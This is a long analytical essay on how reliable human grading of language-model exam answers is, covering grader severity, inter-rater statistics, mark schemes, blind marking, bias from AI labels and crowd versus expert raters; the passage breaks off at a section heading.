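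In Starch's study, ten instructors in Wisconsin graded the same ten scripts. The strictest gave an average of 65.5 points and the most generous 85.1. Differences between the scripts account for about 63% of the variance in the hundred scores, differences in the instructors' severity for 14%, and residual error for 23%. The reliability of one instructor's score is therefore about 0.63, or 0.73 if severity doesn't matter.

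A grader's severity doesn't matter when one person grades everyone and we only want to know who did best. The strictest instructor's ranking had the same top three scripts as the average of all ten instructors, though in a different order, as well as the same fourth-best script and the same two at the bottom. In a study of 57 teachers and 120 papers, Lauterbach (1928) similarly found that scores for a given paper varied a lot, but the teachers ranked the papers reliably.

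As with SciEx, severity becomes a problem when researchers compare one lecturer's scores with a pass mark or with scores from other graders. Adding questions doesn't solve it. Suppose that lecturers' severity has a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, and that the residual error on each question has a standard deviation of 15. If one lecturer grades n questions, the variance of the error in the average score is

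5² + 15²/n

The typical error is 15.8 points with one question, 5.8 with 25, and 5.2 with 100. It never falls below 5 points, however many questions the exam has, because the same lecturer's severity affects every score. A benchmark such as SciEx, which has a single score for each answer, can't be used to estimate how much of the error comes from the lecturer's severity.

National exams partly avoid this problem because different examiners often grade different questions in the same script, so a strict examiner on one question may offset a generous one on the next. Rhead and colleagues relied on this when they assumed that errors on different questions were independent. Independence also explains why their results were better for whole qualifications than for single papers. If an exam has three equally long papers, the total number of points triples, but the typical error in the total grows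 only by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three.

How much it helps to share a script among several examiners depends on how much they differ in severity. In simulations by Holmes and colleagues, the errors in a script's total were on average only about 10% larger when one examiner graded the whole script than when several shared it. These examiners had trained to apply the same standard. Lecturers who have never compared their grading may differ in severity much more.

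A ranking by one lecturer can still go wrong if the lecturer is stricter with some models than with others. For example, a lecturer who dislikes long-winded answers may consistently take points from the model that writes the most. This error doesn't cancel out when we compare the models, and it doesn't shrink when we add questions. The only way to reduce it is to add graders who don't share the dislike.

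### How many graders are enough?

If several graders score each answer independently, their errors partly cancel in the average. With k graders, the error variance falls to one k-th of its original size, while the real differences between answers stay the same. If R is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average is

R<sub>k</sub> = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

A single grader with a reliability of 0.5 is a poor basis for a benchmark, since half of the variance in the scores is error. Averaging the scores of several such graders raises the reliability, which the Spearman–Brown formula puts at 0.67 for two graders, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. Each added grader helps less, and it would take nine to reach 0.90.

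*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, by Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), describes a very similar case. Five language models generated one-sentence explanations of what a speaker was trying to express in interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained evaluators rated 60 of these explanations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, preservation of nuance and coherence, with three evaluators rating each explanation.

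The ICC for one evaluator was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for both nuance and coherence. For the average of three evaluators, it was 0.78 for accuracy and 0.74 for the other two. These higher values aren't independent evidence for the Spearman–Brown formula, because this kind of ICC for an average is mathematically equivalent to applying the formula to the ICC for one evaluator. But they do show that three evaluators can produce a usable average even when each alone is rather unreliable.

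The figures may be slightly too high because Han and colleagues used the consistency version of the ICC, which ignores differences in how strictly evaluators grade. Each evaluator rated only 45 of the 60 sentences, so a strict evaluator would have lowered the average scores of those 45 but not of the other 15. Strictness therefore affects the comparison between sentences and should count as error.

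The formula also assumes that the graders are about equally reliable and make independent errors. Graders who discuss an answer before scoring it will agree more, but their average may be no closer to the true score.

### Answers of middling quality

An ICC also depends on which answers the graders receive. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), shows how strong this effect can be. Four experienced physics instructors graded handwritten exam answers from engineering students at an American university. Students had to work out when a stone thrown from a roof would land, how fast and in what direction it would be moving, and whether it would fall into a pool.

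In the first round, the instructors rated ten answers on six skills, each from 0 to 3. They had written the rubric together and practised with it. Their ICC was 0.88 overall, 0.92 for the seven answers with very high or very low totals, and 0.28 for the three in the middle.

Tang and colleagues conclude that partly correct answers are hard to score consistently, which is plausible because the grader has to decide how much an incomplete argument is worth. But an ICC measures the graders' errors relative to the real differences between the answers, and the three middle answers hardly differed. Their average scores were 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25, while the full set ranged from 4.75 to 18.

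The individual scores in the paper show how much this matters:

| Answers | Variance between answers | Error variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 23.3 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| Middle three | 1.7 | 4.3 | 0.28 |

The error variance, which here includes severity, was only slightly larger for the middle three answers, with the typical error rising from 1.8 to 2.1 points. If it had not risen, the ICC for these answers would still have been only 1.7 / (1.7 + 3.3), or 0.34, so nearly all of the drop from 0.88 comes from choosing three similar answers. The estimate is also very imprecise with so few answers, and one more could have changed it a lot.

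These scores also show that 0.88 is the reliability of a single instructor. Tang and colleagues describe their ICC as the reliability of the average over all raters, but the average over the four instructors would have a reliability of about 0.97.

The low figure for the middle answers can still matter. An instructor whose typical error is 2 points can tell a failing student from an excellent one but can't reliably rank students who are 1 point apart. A benchmark that compares several strong models may also be unable to rank them reliably. As the models become more alike, the ICC will fall even if the lecturers grade as carefully as before.

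Agreement also varied among the six skills. The ICC was 0.93 for recognising that the stone has constant acceleration, but 0.44 for identifying the right principles and 0.41 for carrying out the mathematics. The instructors differed over how much credit to give for the calculation even though the problem had one correct result.

In a second round, the same instructors graded ten other answers with a checklist that gave points for specific steps. The ICC was 0.94 overall and 0.89 for the middle group. The checklist probably helped, but the answers also differed between rounds, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

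Tang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers and recalculated the ICC with the model as a fifth rater. The ICC was 0.89 in the first round and 0.90 to 0.92 in the second. When they added one graded example to the instructions, the ICC for the middle group fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. The example was a perfect answer, which may have given the model little help with partial credit.

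### When a model is closer to the official grade

In some comparisons, a program has come closer to the official grades than a second human expert did. *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error* (Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues, 2024) used 1,600 answers from past exams at IU International University of Applied Sciences in Germany, 100 from each of 16 courses. Four tutors regraded the answers without seeing the official grades. Each covered four courses that they were qualified to grade but had not graded before. A language model that the researchers had trained on the university's past exams graded the same answers.

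| Compared with the official grade | Tutors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference, share of available points | 20% | 11% |
| Mean difference, share of available points | 29% | 18% |
| Correlation | 0.49 | 0.59 |

On a 10-point question, two qualified tutors typically differed by 2 points. In at least 5% of cases, one gave full points and the other gave none. The model's grades were closer to the official grades than the tutors' were in 15 of the 16 courses; the exception was an introductory law course.

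Gobrecht and colleagues treat the official grades as correct and conclude that the model is more consistent than human graders. But an official grade contains the original grader's error, so when a tutor grades the answer again, the difference between the two scores reflects both people's errors. If these errors are independent and equally large, the typical difference is 1.4 times as large as one person's error. A grader that made no errors would therefore be closer to the official grade than a second human would, but so would a grader that made fairly small errors.

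The model also had the advantage of learning from grades that the same university had awarded, so it could learn how generous the official graders usually were and what they tended to reward. The tutors worked there too, but they had not graded exams in these courses. A model that has learned the official graders' habits will reproduce their grades well, even where those habits are mistaken.

Some of the gap also came from the six courses in which the tutors' grades were furthest from the official ones. When Gobrecht and colleagues excluded these courses, the mean difference from the official grades was 22% for the tutors and 18% for the model, and the correlations were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.60. The model could have had a smaller mean difference with almost the same correlation if it avoided extreme scores when it was uncertain.

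### The limit on correlation

Errors in the reference standard also limit how well any other grader can appear to perform. Suppose that a program always gives an answer its true score, T, while the experts' score is T plus an independent error. The correlation between the two is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of the experts' scores. Reliability is the same ratio with variances instead of standard deviations, so

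highest correlation for an error-free grader = √R

If the experts' grades have a reliability of 0.7, a grading program that makes no errors will have a correlation of only about 0.84 with them. At a reliability of 0.5, the correlation will be about 0.71. Someone who expected a perfect grader to reach 1.00 would attribute the experts' errors to the program.

The highest correlation to expect between two human graders is lower than that between a human grader and an error-free program, because both sets of human grades contain errors. Two graders who each have a reliability of 0.7 will correlate at 0.7 on average. A program could therefore correlate at 0.75 with one of them, agreeing with experts better than experts agree with each other, and still be well short of error-free.

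In the German exams, if the official graders and the tutors were equally reliable, their correlation of 0.49 estimates that reliability. An error-free grader's correlation with the official grades would then be about 0.70, and the model's was 0.59. Without the six excluded courses, that limit rises to about 0.77, but the model's correlation rises only to 0.60. By this estimate, the model made many errors of its own, even though its grades were closer to the official grades than the tutors' were.

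The Texas computer science answers allow a similar check. The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.586, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the reliability of their average was about 0.74. An error-free program could have reached a correlation of about 0.86 with that average. The best program of 2011 reached only 0.518, as Gobrecht and colleagues note, so the graders' errors explain only a small part of its poor result.

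The limit holds only if the program's errors are unrelated to the experts'. If a program has learned to reward the same irrelevant features as the experts, such as technical vocabulary, these shared errors can raise its correlation above √R, and therefore above a perfect grader's.

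## What does the reliability of a lecturer's grade depend on?

Part of the disagreement between graders comes from how researchers organise the grading, which is easier to change than the graders themselves. A detailed mark scheme and a second grader probably help most. Blind marking is the hardest condition to meet, because graders can often recognise a model by its style.

### Mark schemes

Without a mark scheme, each lecturer decides alone what a complete answer contains and how much each part is worth, as the geometry teachers did in 1913.

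A vague marking scheme leaves most grading decisions to the lecturer. For example, a 2-point SciEx question asks why a search model needs irrelevant passages in its training. If the scheme only offers "2 points for a correct explanation", lecturers will disagree about how many points a partial explanation should get. A detailed scheme might give 1 point for saying that the irrelevant passages teach the model to keep unrelated texts apart, and 1 point for saying that it could otherwise place all texts at the same spot. It might also specify that a good example counts as an explanation and that "they improve the training" earns no points.

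The best evidence that a detailed marking scheme makes grades more reliable comes from Tang and colleagues' study of physics instructors. The instructors agreed much more closely on middling answers once they had a checklist of steps, although they graded different answers with the checklist than without it. In the Thai bar exam, an ambiguous marking scheme for one question caused almost all of the disagreement.

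A detailed scheme also helps a grader who has never taught the course. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) gave language models a detailed rubric for law exams, and the models' grades correlated with the professor's at up to 0.93, so the rubric probably contained much of what the professor rewarded. A second professor might have agreed with the first more closely than the models did, or less closely.

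A scheme can also be wrong. This is a particular risk with models, which may solve a problem in a way that no student has tried. Lecturers can reduce this risk by testing the scheme on a few real answers, adding correct alternatives as they find them, and regrading the earlier answers.

Grading schemes for language models' answers also need rules that lecturers rarely write down for students' answers. In SciEx, models often wrote "true" and then argued for the opposite. One lecturer might give a point for the correct word, while another might give nothing because of the contradiction. The scheme should include a rule for such answers before grading starts.

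### Graders who set the question

When lecturers grade answers to questions they wrote, their grades are mainly more valid, and there is only weak evidence that they are more reliable. The Thai examiners disagreed widely even though they had written the questions, and the mathematicians who wrote IMProofBench problems often gave different scores from a second mathematician.

Setters may also be too attached to the solution they had in mind. A sensible arrangement is for the setter to write the mark scheme, including the purpose of each question and any alternative solutions, and then grade alongside someone who did not help write it.

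### Standardisation

No mark scheme can specify how strict to be with every vague sentence, so graders need examples. When several people grade a module at the University of Reading in England, they first hold a "calibration session", in which they all grade the same few submissions, compare their grades and agree on the right one wherever they differ (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*).

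After the grading, a moderator who did not grade any of the work reads a random sample of the submissions, along with every one that failed or that a marker flagged. The moderator checks whether the grades are consistent and appropriate but does not regrade the work.

The College Board readers of 1922 agreed closely after working together for several days, which suggests that standardisation can be very effective. Brimi's teachers had also trained in a common method, but not in how many points each trait was worth, and their scores varied widely. Some of this difference may be due to the subject, since the College Board readers graded mathematics and Brimi's teachers graded an essay, but the comparison suggests that graders should practise awarding points as well as describing quality.

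For a benchmark, lecturers should practise on model answers as well as student ones, because students less often write the difficult kind of answer, which is well written but says little. It also helps to have lecturers regrade some answers later, since they can become stricter or more generous as they go.

### Double marking

Two lecturers who grade the same answer can catch each other's mistakes, but only if the second lecturer can't see the first score. Someone who would have given 6 points may well accept a 7 that is already on the page.

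*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used three or four graders for each essay, more than most benchmarks do. The graders, recruited online, had a master's degree or doctorate and scored accuracy, use of evidence, relevance and other qualities from 0 to 10. To encourage consistency, the researchers told them that scoring similarly to other graders would improve their chances of a bonus.

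A bonus for agreeing with other graders rewards care, but also guessing what the others will think. A grader who recognises that an odd-looking answer is correct, but expects the others to miss it, will do better by giving it a low score. The bonus could therefore make the grades more reliable but less valid. Basing it on a few answers that a panel of experts has already discussed and scored would be safer.

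Researchers also need to decide in advance how to settle disagreements, or the more senior lecturer may decide the grade. A common rule is to average two scores that are close and call in a third grader when they are far apart. Suppose each lecturer's typical error is 1 point on a 10-point question. The difference between two lecturers then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points and exceeds 2 points for about 16% of answers, so consulting a third lecturer only for those answers adds little work.

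Averaging grades makes sense when lecturers disagree about how much an unfinished argument is worth, but less sense when one of them has found an error that the other missed. If one lecturer gives a proof 9 points and another gives it 3 because they think the fourth line is false, the average of 6 is wrong whether or not they are right. The second lecturer should point to the line so that the others can check it.

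### Marking order

A lecturer who has just read an excellent answer may grade the same examinee's next one more generously. This is a form of the halo effect, which *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) describes as previous experience with a student influencing later evaluations. Most teachers form their impressions of students over months, so the effect within one anonymous script may be smaller.

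A grader's early impression of examinees is especially misleading if the quality of their answers is uneven, as it was with the first models. In *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT took law exams and scored near or above the class average on some questions and close to zero on others.

The halo effect also doesn't average out over a long exam, because it moves all of an examinee's scores in the same direction. Suppose the ordinary error on each question has a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, and the lecturer's impression of the script adds an error of 3 points to every answer. The impression then raises the typical error in the average from 3 points to 4.2 over 25 questions, and from 1.5 to 3.4 over 100. Unlike severity, this error differs between examinees, so it can change their ranking.

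Grades are more reliable when the lecturer grades every examinee's answer to the first question, then every answer to the second, and so on. The software should hide the earlier scores. It should also shuffle the examinees for each question, because an average answer can look poor after three excellent ones. Grading by question also helps the lecturer keep one part of the mark scheme in mind, and a lecturer who becomes stricter during the afternoon will be stricter with everyone.

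The benefit of grading by question may be modest. In the Ofqual simulations, errors were only slightly larger when one examiner graded a whole script, and that increase probably includes some halo effect. But changing the order takes almost no effort. The SciEx software could have listed the answers by question instead of by model.

### Can graders recognise a model?

Blind marking usually means hiding the student's name, but when the answers come from models, researchers have to hide both which model wrote the answer and the fact that a model wrote it. SciEx hid which model wrote each answer, but not that a model wrote it.

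Markers can often recognise a model's work by its style. In a university coding course, markers distinguished AI work from student work with 85.3% accuracy, according to *A comparison of human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 performance*. They rated each submission from 0 ("definitely AI") to 3 ("definitely human"). GPT-3.5's work averaged 0.03 and the students' 2.37. GPT-4's work was harder to recognise, especially with more carefully designed prompts, which raised its average from 0.47 to 1.17.

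UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that high-school teachers who were shown pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, identified the right author about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These graders knew that they were looking for AI. Lecturers who are busy grading an ordinary exam may notice much less.

### GPT-4 in Reading's psychology exams

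In summer 2023, Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to real psychology exams at the University of Reading without telling the markers. They made 63 submissions across five undergraduate modules, using accounts the university had set up for 33 invented students. Real students made 1,134 submissions. Students took the exams at home and could use books, course materials and the internet.

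Three modules asked for four short answers of up to 200 words each, and the other two asked for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 the question with a standard instruction to refer to academic literature. They deleted some reference lists and added basic formatting to the essays, but otherwise left its answers unchanged, which is probably less effort than a student trying to cheat would have made.

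The markers were academic staff and trained doctoral students, and nearly all knew that students might use AI. The department had advised them to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material from outside the module, and references that didn't support the claims. Even so, they flagged only 4 of the 63 submissions for any kind of misconduct, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of the flags.

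Scarfe and colleagues excluded the four flagged GPT-4 submissions from their analysis of grades. The other GPT-4 submissions scored on average about 5 percentage points, or just over half a grade boundary, higher than the students' submissions. Only 16% of student submissions scored higher than GPT-4's median on the same module.

For each module, the researchers also drew a random group of student submissions, equal in number to GPT-4's, compared the two groups' median grades, and repeated this 100,000 times. GPT-4's median was higher in nearly every draw in four modules and in 19% of draws in the fifth. The overall figure of 83.4% is evidently the average over the five modules.

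This does not mean that a single GPT-4 submission had an 83.4% chance of beating a single student's. A group's median varies much less than an individual score, so the side with even a modest lead scores higher in most draws. For example, if student scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the median of 16 students would typically vary by about 3 points, and a side with a 5-point lead would score higher in about 19 draws out of 20.

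The fifth module, where GPT-4 did worse than the students, was the only one from the final year. Scarfe and colleagues note that this result would fit a weakness in GPT-4's abstract reasoning, but they submitted only three essays to that module, far too few to test that explanation.

Some of the real students had probably used AI too, so the study may not compare GPT-4 with unaided students. It also doesn't show that GPT-4's answers deserved their grades, because no one rechecked their accuracy. The markers may have been too generous to fluent prose. They may also have suspected some of the answers counted as undetected, but hesitated to accuse a student of misconduct without proof.

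The study is still encouraging for a benchmark because it shows that the same people can grade language models' answers and students' answers with the same rubric and under the same conditions.

### Blind grading in law

At Minnesota, one of the four law professors produced ChatGPT's answers and graded none of them. The others graded the exams for their own courses, with ChatGPT's mixed among the students'. ChatGPT came 36th of 40 in constitutional law, 18th of 19 in employee benefits and last of 75 in torts. It came 66th of 67 in taxation, but that exam was entirely multiple choice, so blind grading made no difference.

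ChatGPT did better on essays (17th percentile on average) than on multiple-choice questions (7th percentile). It may have been better at essays, or the professors may have graded its prose generously. Choi and colleagues describe the essays as clear and free of typos, "perhaps even suspiciously so" for a timed exam. The professors may therefore have guessed which script was ChatGPT's, even though no one had told them.

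Later models did much better under blind conditions. In the contract law study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), the 16 professors made 2,918 comparisons and preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. Even the professor who chose AI answers least often chose them 56% of the time. But blind grading doesn't always favour models, and they scored low in the Thai bar exam.

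The Maryland professors who gave o3 three A+s in 2025 wanted their next experiment to be "truly" blind. According to TaxProf Blog, they planned to have the registrar paste the model's answers into the usual exam software. They also planned to tell the model to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as students do under time pressure, and then test whether they could pick out its answers.

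Adding deliberate mistakes to a model's answers may hide which answers the model wrote, but it could also lower the model's grade if the exam rewards good writing. If writing doesn't count, it would be better to correct the students' spelling.

### The effect of an AI label

Researchers can measure the effect of knowing the author by showing people the same text with different author labels. In these experiments, people usually rate a text lower if they think AI wrote it.

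| Study | Judges | Result with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Proksch, Schühle and colleagues (2024) | 164 people recruited through university mailing lists | 0.17 to 0.30 points lower on a 7-point quality scale |
| Cao and Zhou (2026) | 60 master's students in translation | 12.35 instead of 13.67 points out of 15 |
| *The human-authorship halo* (2025) | Readers choosing between literary texts | AI text chosen 47.8% of the time instead of 61.5% |
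| *Know Your Author* (2026) | About 250 readers of short fiction | 0.20 points lower, but not statistically significant |

In *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship*, Proksch and colleagues took six texts written by ChatGPT and randomly labelled them as written by a human or an AI. The label made a larger difference for texts about morality than for texts about technology. It affected how competent the author seemed much more than how good the text seemed. The researchers excluded 58 people who misremembered an author, so the remaining participants had all paid attention to the labels, which probably made the effect larger than it would be among ordinary readers.

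Cao and Zhou's *Human or machine?* is closer to grading, because the students had professional training and scored translations for fidelity, fluency and completeness. The difference of 1.32 points is about 11% of the range from 3 to 15, compared with 3% to 5% of the range in Proksch and colleagues' experiment.

The literary experiment swapped the labels on both texts at once, so its difference of 13.7 percentage points combines the harm of an AI label with the benefit of a human one. Language models acting as judges showed the same bias 2.5 times as strongly.

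The fiction study found no reliable effect, but it doesn't really contradict the others, because its sample was too small to settle the question. With roughly 85 readers per label and a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, the true effect could be zero or as large as the one Proksch and colleagues found. Even when an effect appears, it can be very small. Students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when the label named ChatGPT, but *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* notes that all the questions received high ratings and that the practical difference was limited.

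If lecturers were biased to the same degree, a model might lose about 3 to 11 points out of 100 when they knew its answers came from a model. That could explain why Mixtral scored 4 points below the students in SciEx, but not why Claude scored 14 points above them, since the bias would have reduced Claude's lead. This estimate is rough because the people in these experiments weren't lecturers grading exams. A detailed mark scheme would also leave less room for bias.

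### Suspicion without a label

People still guess whether AI wrote a text when the label is removed. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some readers thought comments labelled as human seemed too polished and suspected that AI had written them. Others noticed typos or emotional language in comments labelled as AI and decided that a person must have written them.

A wrong guess about whether a student used AI can affect the grade. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* reports on interviews with 33 academics, some of whom said they lower grades on suspicion. One argued that if two assignments are equally good, the student who worked without AI deserves the higher grade. That argument concerns fairness between students and shouldn't apply to a benchmark, where the examinee is openly a model, but lecturers may still deduct points out of habit. *The Impact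 Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments* (2025) reports that markers who suspect AI make mistakes in both directions.

It is difficult to measure how much a grader's guess about who wrote an essay changes the grade. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical and humanities experts graded essays without knowing who had written them. When the medical experts identified the author correctly, they gave the students' essays clearly higher ratings for style, logic and scientific quality. Perhaps they graded essays more generously when they believed a human had written them. But the same pattern would appear if they assumed that the better essays were by students, because they would then be right mainly when the student's essay was good.

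Researchers can separate these explanations by asking two lecturers to grade each answer and then guess whether a student or a model wrote it. When their guesses differ, any difference in their scores can't come from the quality of the answer. After correcting for how harshly each lecturer generally grades, the average difference over many such answers would show how much suspicion matters.

### Fluent answers

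Labeling an answer as a model's makes graders harsher, but fluent prose may make them more generous, because lecturers have learned from students to associate good writing with good content. The lecturers in SciEx noticed that this link is weaker in models' answers, but they may not have corrected for it.

Stockholm University's *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* found that teachers in four humanities and social science departments, grading exam answers blind, were more critical of the students' texts than of ChatGPT's. Fluency may have misled them, or ChatGPT's answers may have been better. A cleaner test would rewrite a single answer in both clumsy and polished prose without changing the content, and have different lecturers grade each version. The difference in average scores would be the effect of fluency.

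Salinas and colleagues measured features of each answer, such as its length, structure, readability and references to legal sources, and examined which ones predicted the professors' choices. The professors chose longer answers more often and answers with shorter words and sentences less often, so they didn't seem to favor simple prose.

The researchers then used these features to predict how often the AI answers should win. The AI answers consistently won more often than predicted, and the difference was largest where the features gave them the least advantage. So their content was probably better too, although a program that counts words and phrases can't capture everything about style.

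### Do longer answers earn more points?

Dinh and colleagues suggest that models benefit from writing longer answers because these are more likely to contain something correct. Whether this is true depends on the question and the mark scheme.

Suppose that a question offers 1 point for each of two causes, and that an examinee who doesn't know the answer can think of ten plausible ones, including the correct two. Naming three at random earns 0.6 points on average, while naming eight earns 1.6. If the grader deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong cause, both strategies earn zero on average. The grader could instead count only the first two causes named, so that listing more doesn't raise the expected score.

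Every step of a proof has to be right, so a longer proof is more likely to contain an error. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a ten-step proof has a 60% chance of being correct throughout, and a twenty-step proof has a 36% chance. Length raises the grade of a bad proof only if the lecturer gives partial credit generously or gets tired and misses the error.

In the Reading study, students and GPT-4 had the same word limits. GPT-4's short answers were roughly the required length, and its essays tended to be too short unless the researchers asked it to continue. It still scored higher than the students in four of the five modules, so its lead can't have come from exceeding the word limits. In SciEx, five of the seven models scored below the student average despite their long answers.

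Length is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good grade. It may still earn a model a few extra points on questions that ask for a list or a broad discussion. The law professors' preference for longer answers fits this, but those answers may also have contained more useful material. The fairest solution is to give models the same word limit as students and ignore anything beyond it.

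### What studies report

Studies of models usually report who graded the answers and whether the graders knew which model wrote them, but give less detail about how the graders prepared or the order in which they graded the answers.

| Condition | SciEx | Minnesota law exams | Reading exams | Contract law questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark scheme | Reference answers for most questions | Not described | Rubric | None, since professors chose the better answer |
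| Graders set the questions | Generally | Presumably | Not stated | Yes, as a group |
| Standardisation | Not described | Not described | Yes, if several markers | Not described |
| More than one grader | No | No | Moderator read a sample | Yes, for some pairs |
| Graders unaware of AI authorship | No | Yes, for written answers | Yes | Yes, for each answer |
| Order of grading | Listed by model | Not described | Not described | Pairs of answers to one question |

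The researchers may have taken some of the missing steps without reporting them, but readers need to know about those steps to judge how reliable the grades are.

### A protocol for 100 model answers

Suppose researchers want to compare five models on 20 questions worth 10 points each, which gives 100 model answers. Two lecturers will grade all of them, and one of the two set the questions.

1. The lecturer who set the questions writes a mark scheme that lists the points for each step, acceptable alternatives, and what to do about contradictions and wrong additions.
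2. An assistant who won't grade anything collects the model answers, using the same word limit as for students. The assistant adds two typed student answers to each question, which brings the total to 140. They then remove names, repeated questions and unusual formatting, and give each answer a random code.
3. Both lecturers independently grade ten practice answers that aren't part of the 140. At least half come from models, and some are well written but wrong. The lecturers discuss every difference and revise the mark scheme.
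4. The lecturers grade the 140 answers separately, one question at a time. The software shuffles the seven answers to each question differently for each lecturer and hides all other scores. The lecturers know that the answers come from both students and models.
5. After saving each score, the lecturer guesses whether a student or a model wrote the answer. The lecturer can't go back and change the score.
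6. Ten answers appear again at the end under new codes, to show how consistent each lecturer is.
7. If two scores differ by no more than 2 points, the final score is their average. Otherwise, a third lecturer grades the answer without seeing the other scores. If the dispute is about a specific error, the three check it together and grade accordingly. If it is about partial credit, they use the average of all three scores.

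Four answers to one question might turn out like this:

| Answer | First lecturer | Second lecturer | Third lecturer | Final score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7 | 8 | 7 | – | 7.5 | Scores are close |
| D2 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | Scores are equal |
| T4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.3 | Dispute about partial credit |
| M9 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 | All three confirm a false step, which the scheme caps at 3 points |

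If each lecturer's typical error is 1 point, about 22 of the 140 answers will need a third score. The lecturers will award about 342 scores, including those for practice answers and repeats. The researchers should publish how closely the first two lecturers agreed before they had any discussion, since the final scores won't show their differences. They should also publish each lecturer's average score, the results for the repeated answers, and how often the guesses about authorship were right.

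Even this protocol can't separate models with very close scores. With two independent scores per answer, the typical grading error is about 3.2 points out of 200 (1.6%) in one model's total, and about 2.2 percentage points in the difference between two models. The models would need to be roughly 4.5 percentage points apart before grading error became an unlikely explanation for the gap, and a different set of 20 questions could change the result further. A gap like the 1.2 percentage points between Claude and GPT-4V in SciEx would be much too small to interpret.

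## Is crowd-sourced evaluation less rigorous than expert grading?

Crowd-sourced evaluation is usually less rigorous than expert grading, though not quite for the reason given in SciEx. Dinh and colleagues called lecturers' grades more reliable than crowd-sourced ones, but they had no crowd grades for the SciEx answers to compare them with. In studies that compared the two groups, experts were better at telling good texts from bad ones and paid more attention to factual errors. But experts didn't always agree with one another more closely than the crowd did, and some of the crowd's poor results came from how researchers set up the task.

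These comparisons used stories, translations, summaries and answers to everyday questions rather than exam scripts. The gap could well be larger for exams, since someone who has never studied algorithms can't check a proof about them.

The word "crowd" covers very different groups. Paid online workers do short tasks for small fees on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Users of a voting site ask their own question and pick the better of two answers, usually without pay. A screened panel consists of paid workers who first passed tests of attention and skill.

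### Stories by people and by GPT-2

Karpinska and colleagues compared paid crowd workers with English teachers as raters of short stories. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write another story for each prompt. No story was longer than 150 words. Raters scored grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5, and each story received three ratings. Many of GPT-2's stories soon drifted away from the prompt, so a careful reader should have given them lower scores.

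The workers needed an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and had to live in an English-speaking country. Some rated only human stories, some rated only GPT-2's, and others saw one of each side by side. Three teachers rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 of GPT-2's, without being told that a machine had written the second batch.

| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
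|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The teachers clearly distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's, while workers who saw only one kind barely did. On coherence, the workers scored GPT-2 close to how the teachers did, and mainly erred by underrating the human stories. On relevance, they rated GPT-2 much too highly. Neither group saw a real difference in grammar, which is reasonable because GPT-2's grammar was generally good.

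When workers saw both stories together, the gaps grew to about two-thirds of the teachers'. Workers could evidently recognise the weaker story, but they didn't know what deserved a 3 or a 4 without something to compare it with. The most common design in the papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed had workers score texts on a 5-point scale, often with no human-written text for comparison.

### Hurried workers

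The ranges in the table come from repeating the same task on three different days, with the same 200 human stories and filters but new workers each day. The average coherence rating was 4.11, then 3.92, then 4.05, and the average relevance rating was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. A team that used the third day's ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did.

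Many workers spent so little time on each task that they could hardly have read the stories. Mechanical Turk's reported times are too long because workers often accept several tasks at once and do them one after another, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. By that measure, one worker with a reported average of 360 seconds per task had spent an average of 22 seconds.

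On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time per task was under 40 seconds, with the share ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments. Removing these workers from the second day's results raised the average coherence score of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, almost the teachers' score. Requiring an approval rate of 99% and 10,000 approved tasks hardly reduced the share of hurried ratings. Employers on the site rarely reject work, so almost everyone has a high approval rate.

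The teachers slowed down when the text was bad, averaging 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on one of GPT-2's, partly because they tried to work out what the author had meant. The crowd workers sped up, from an average of 135 seconds on a human story to 92 on one of GPT-2's. They still spent longer than the teachers on both, so time alone doesn't explain the teachers' better judgment.

### Did the teachers agree more?

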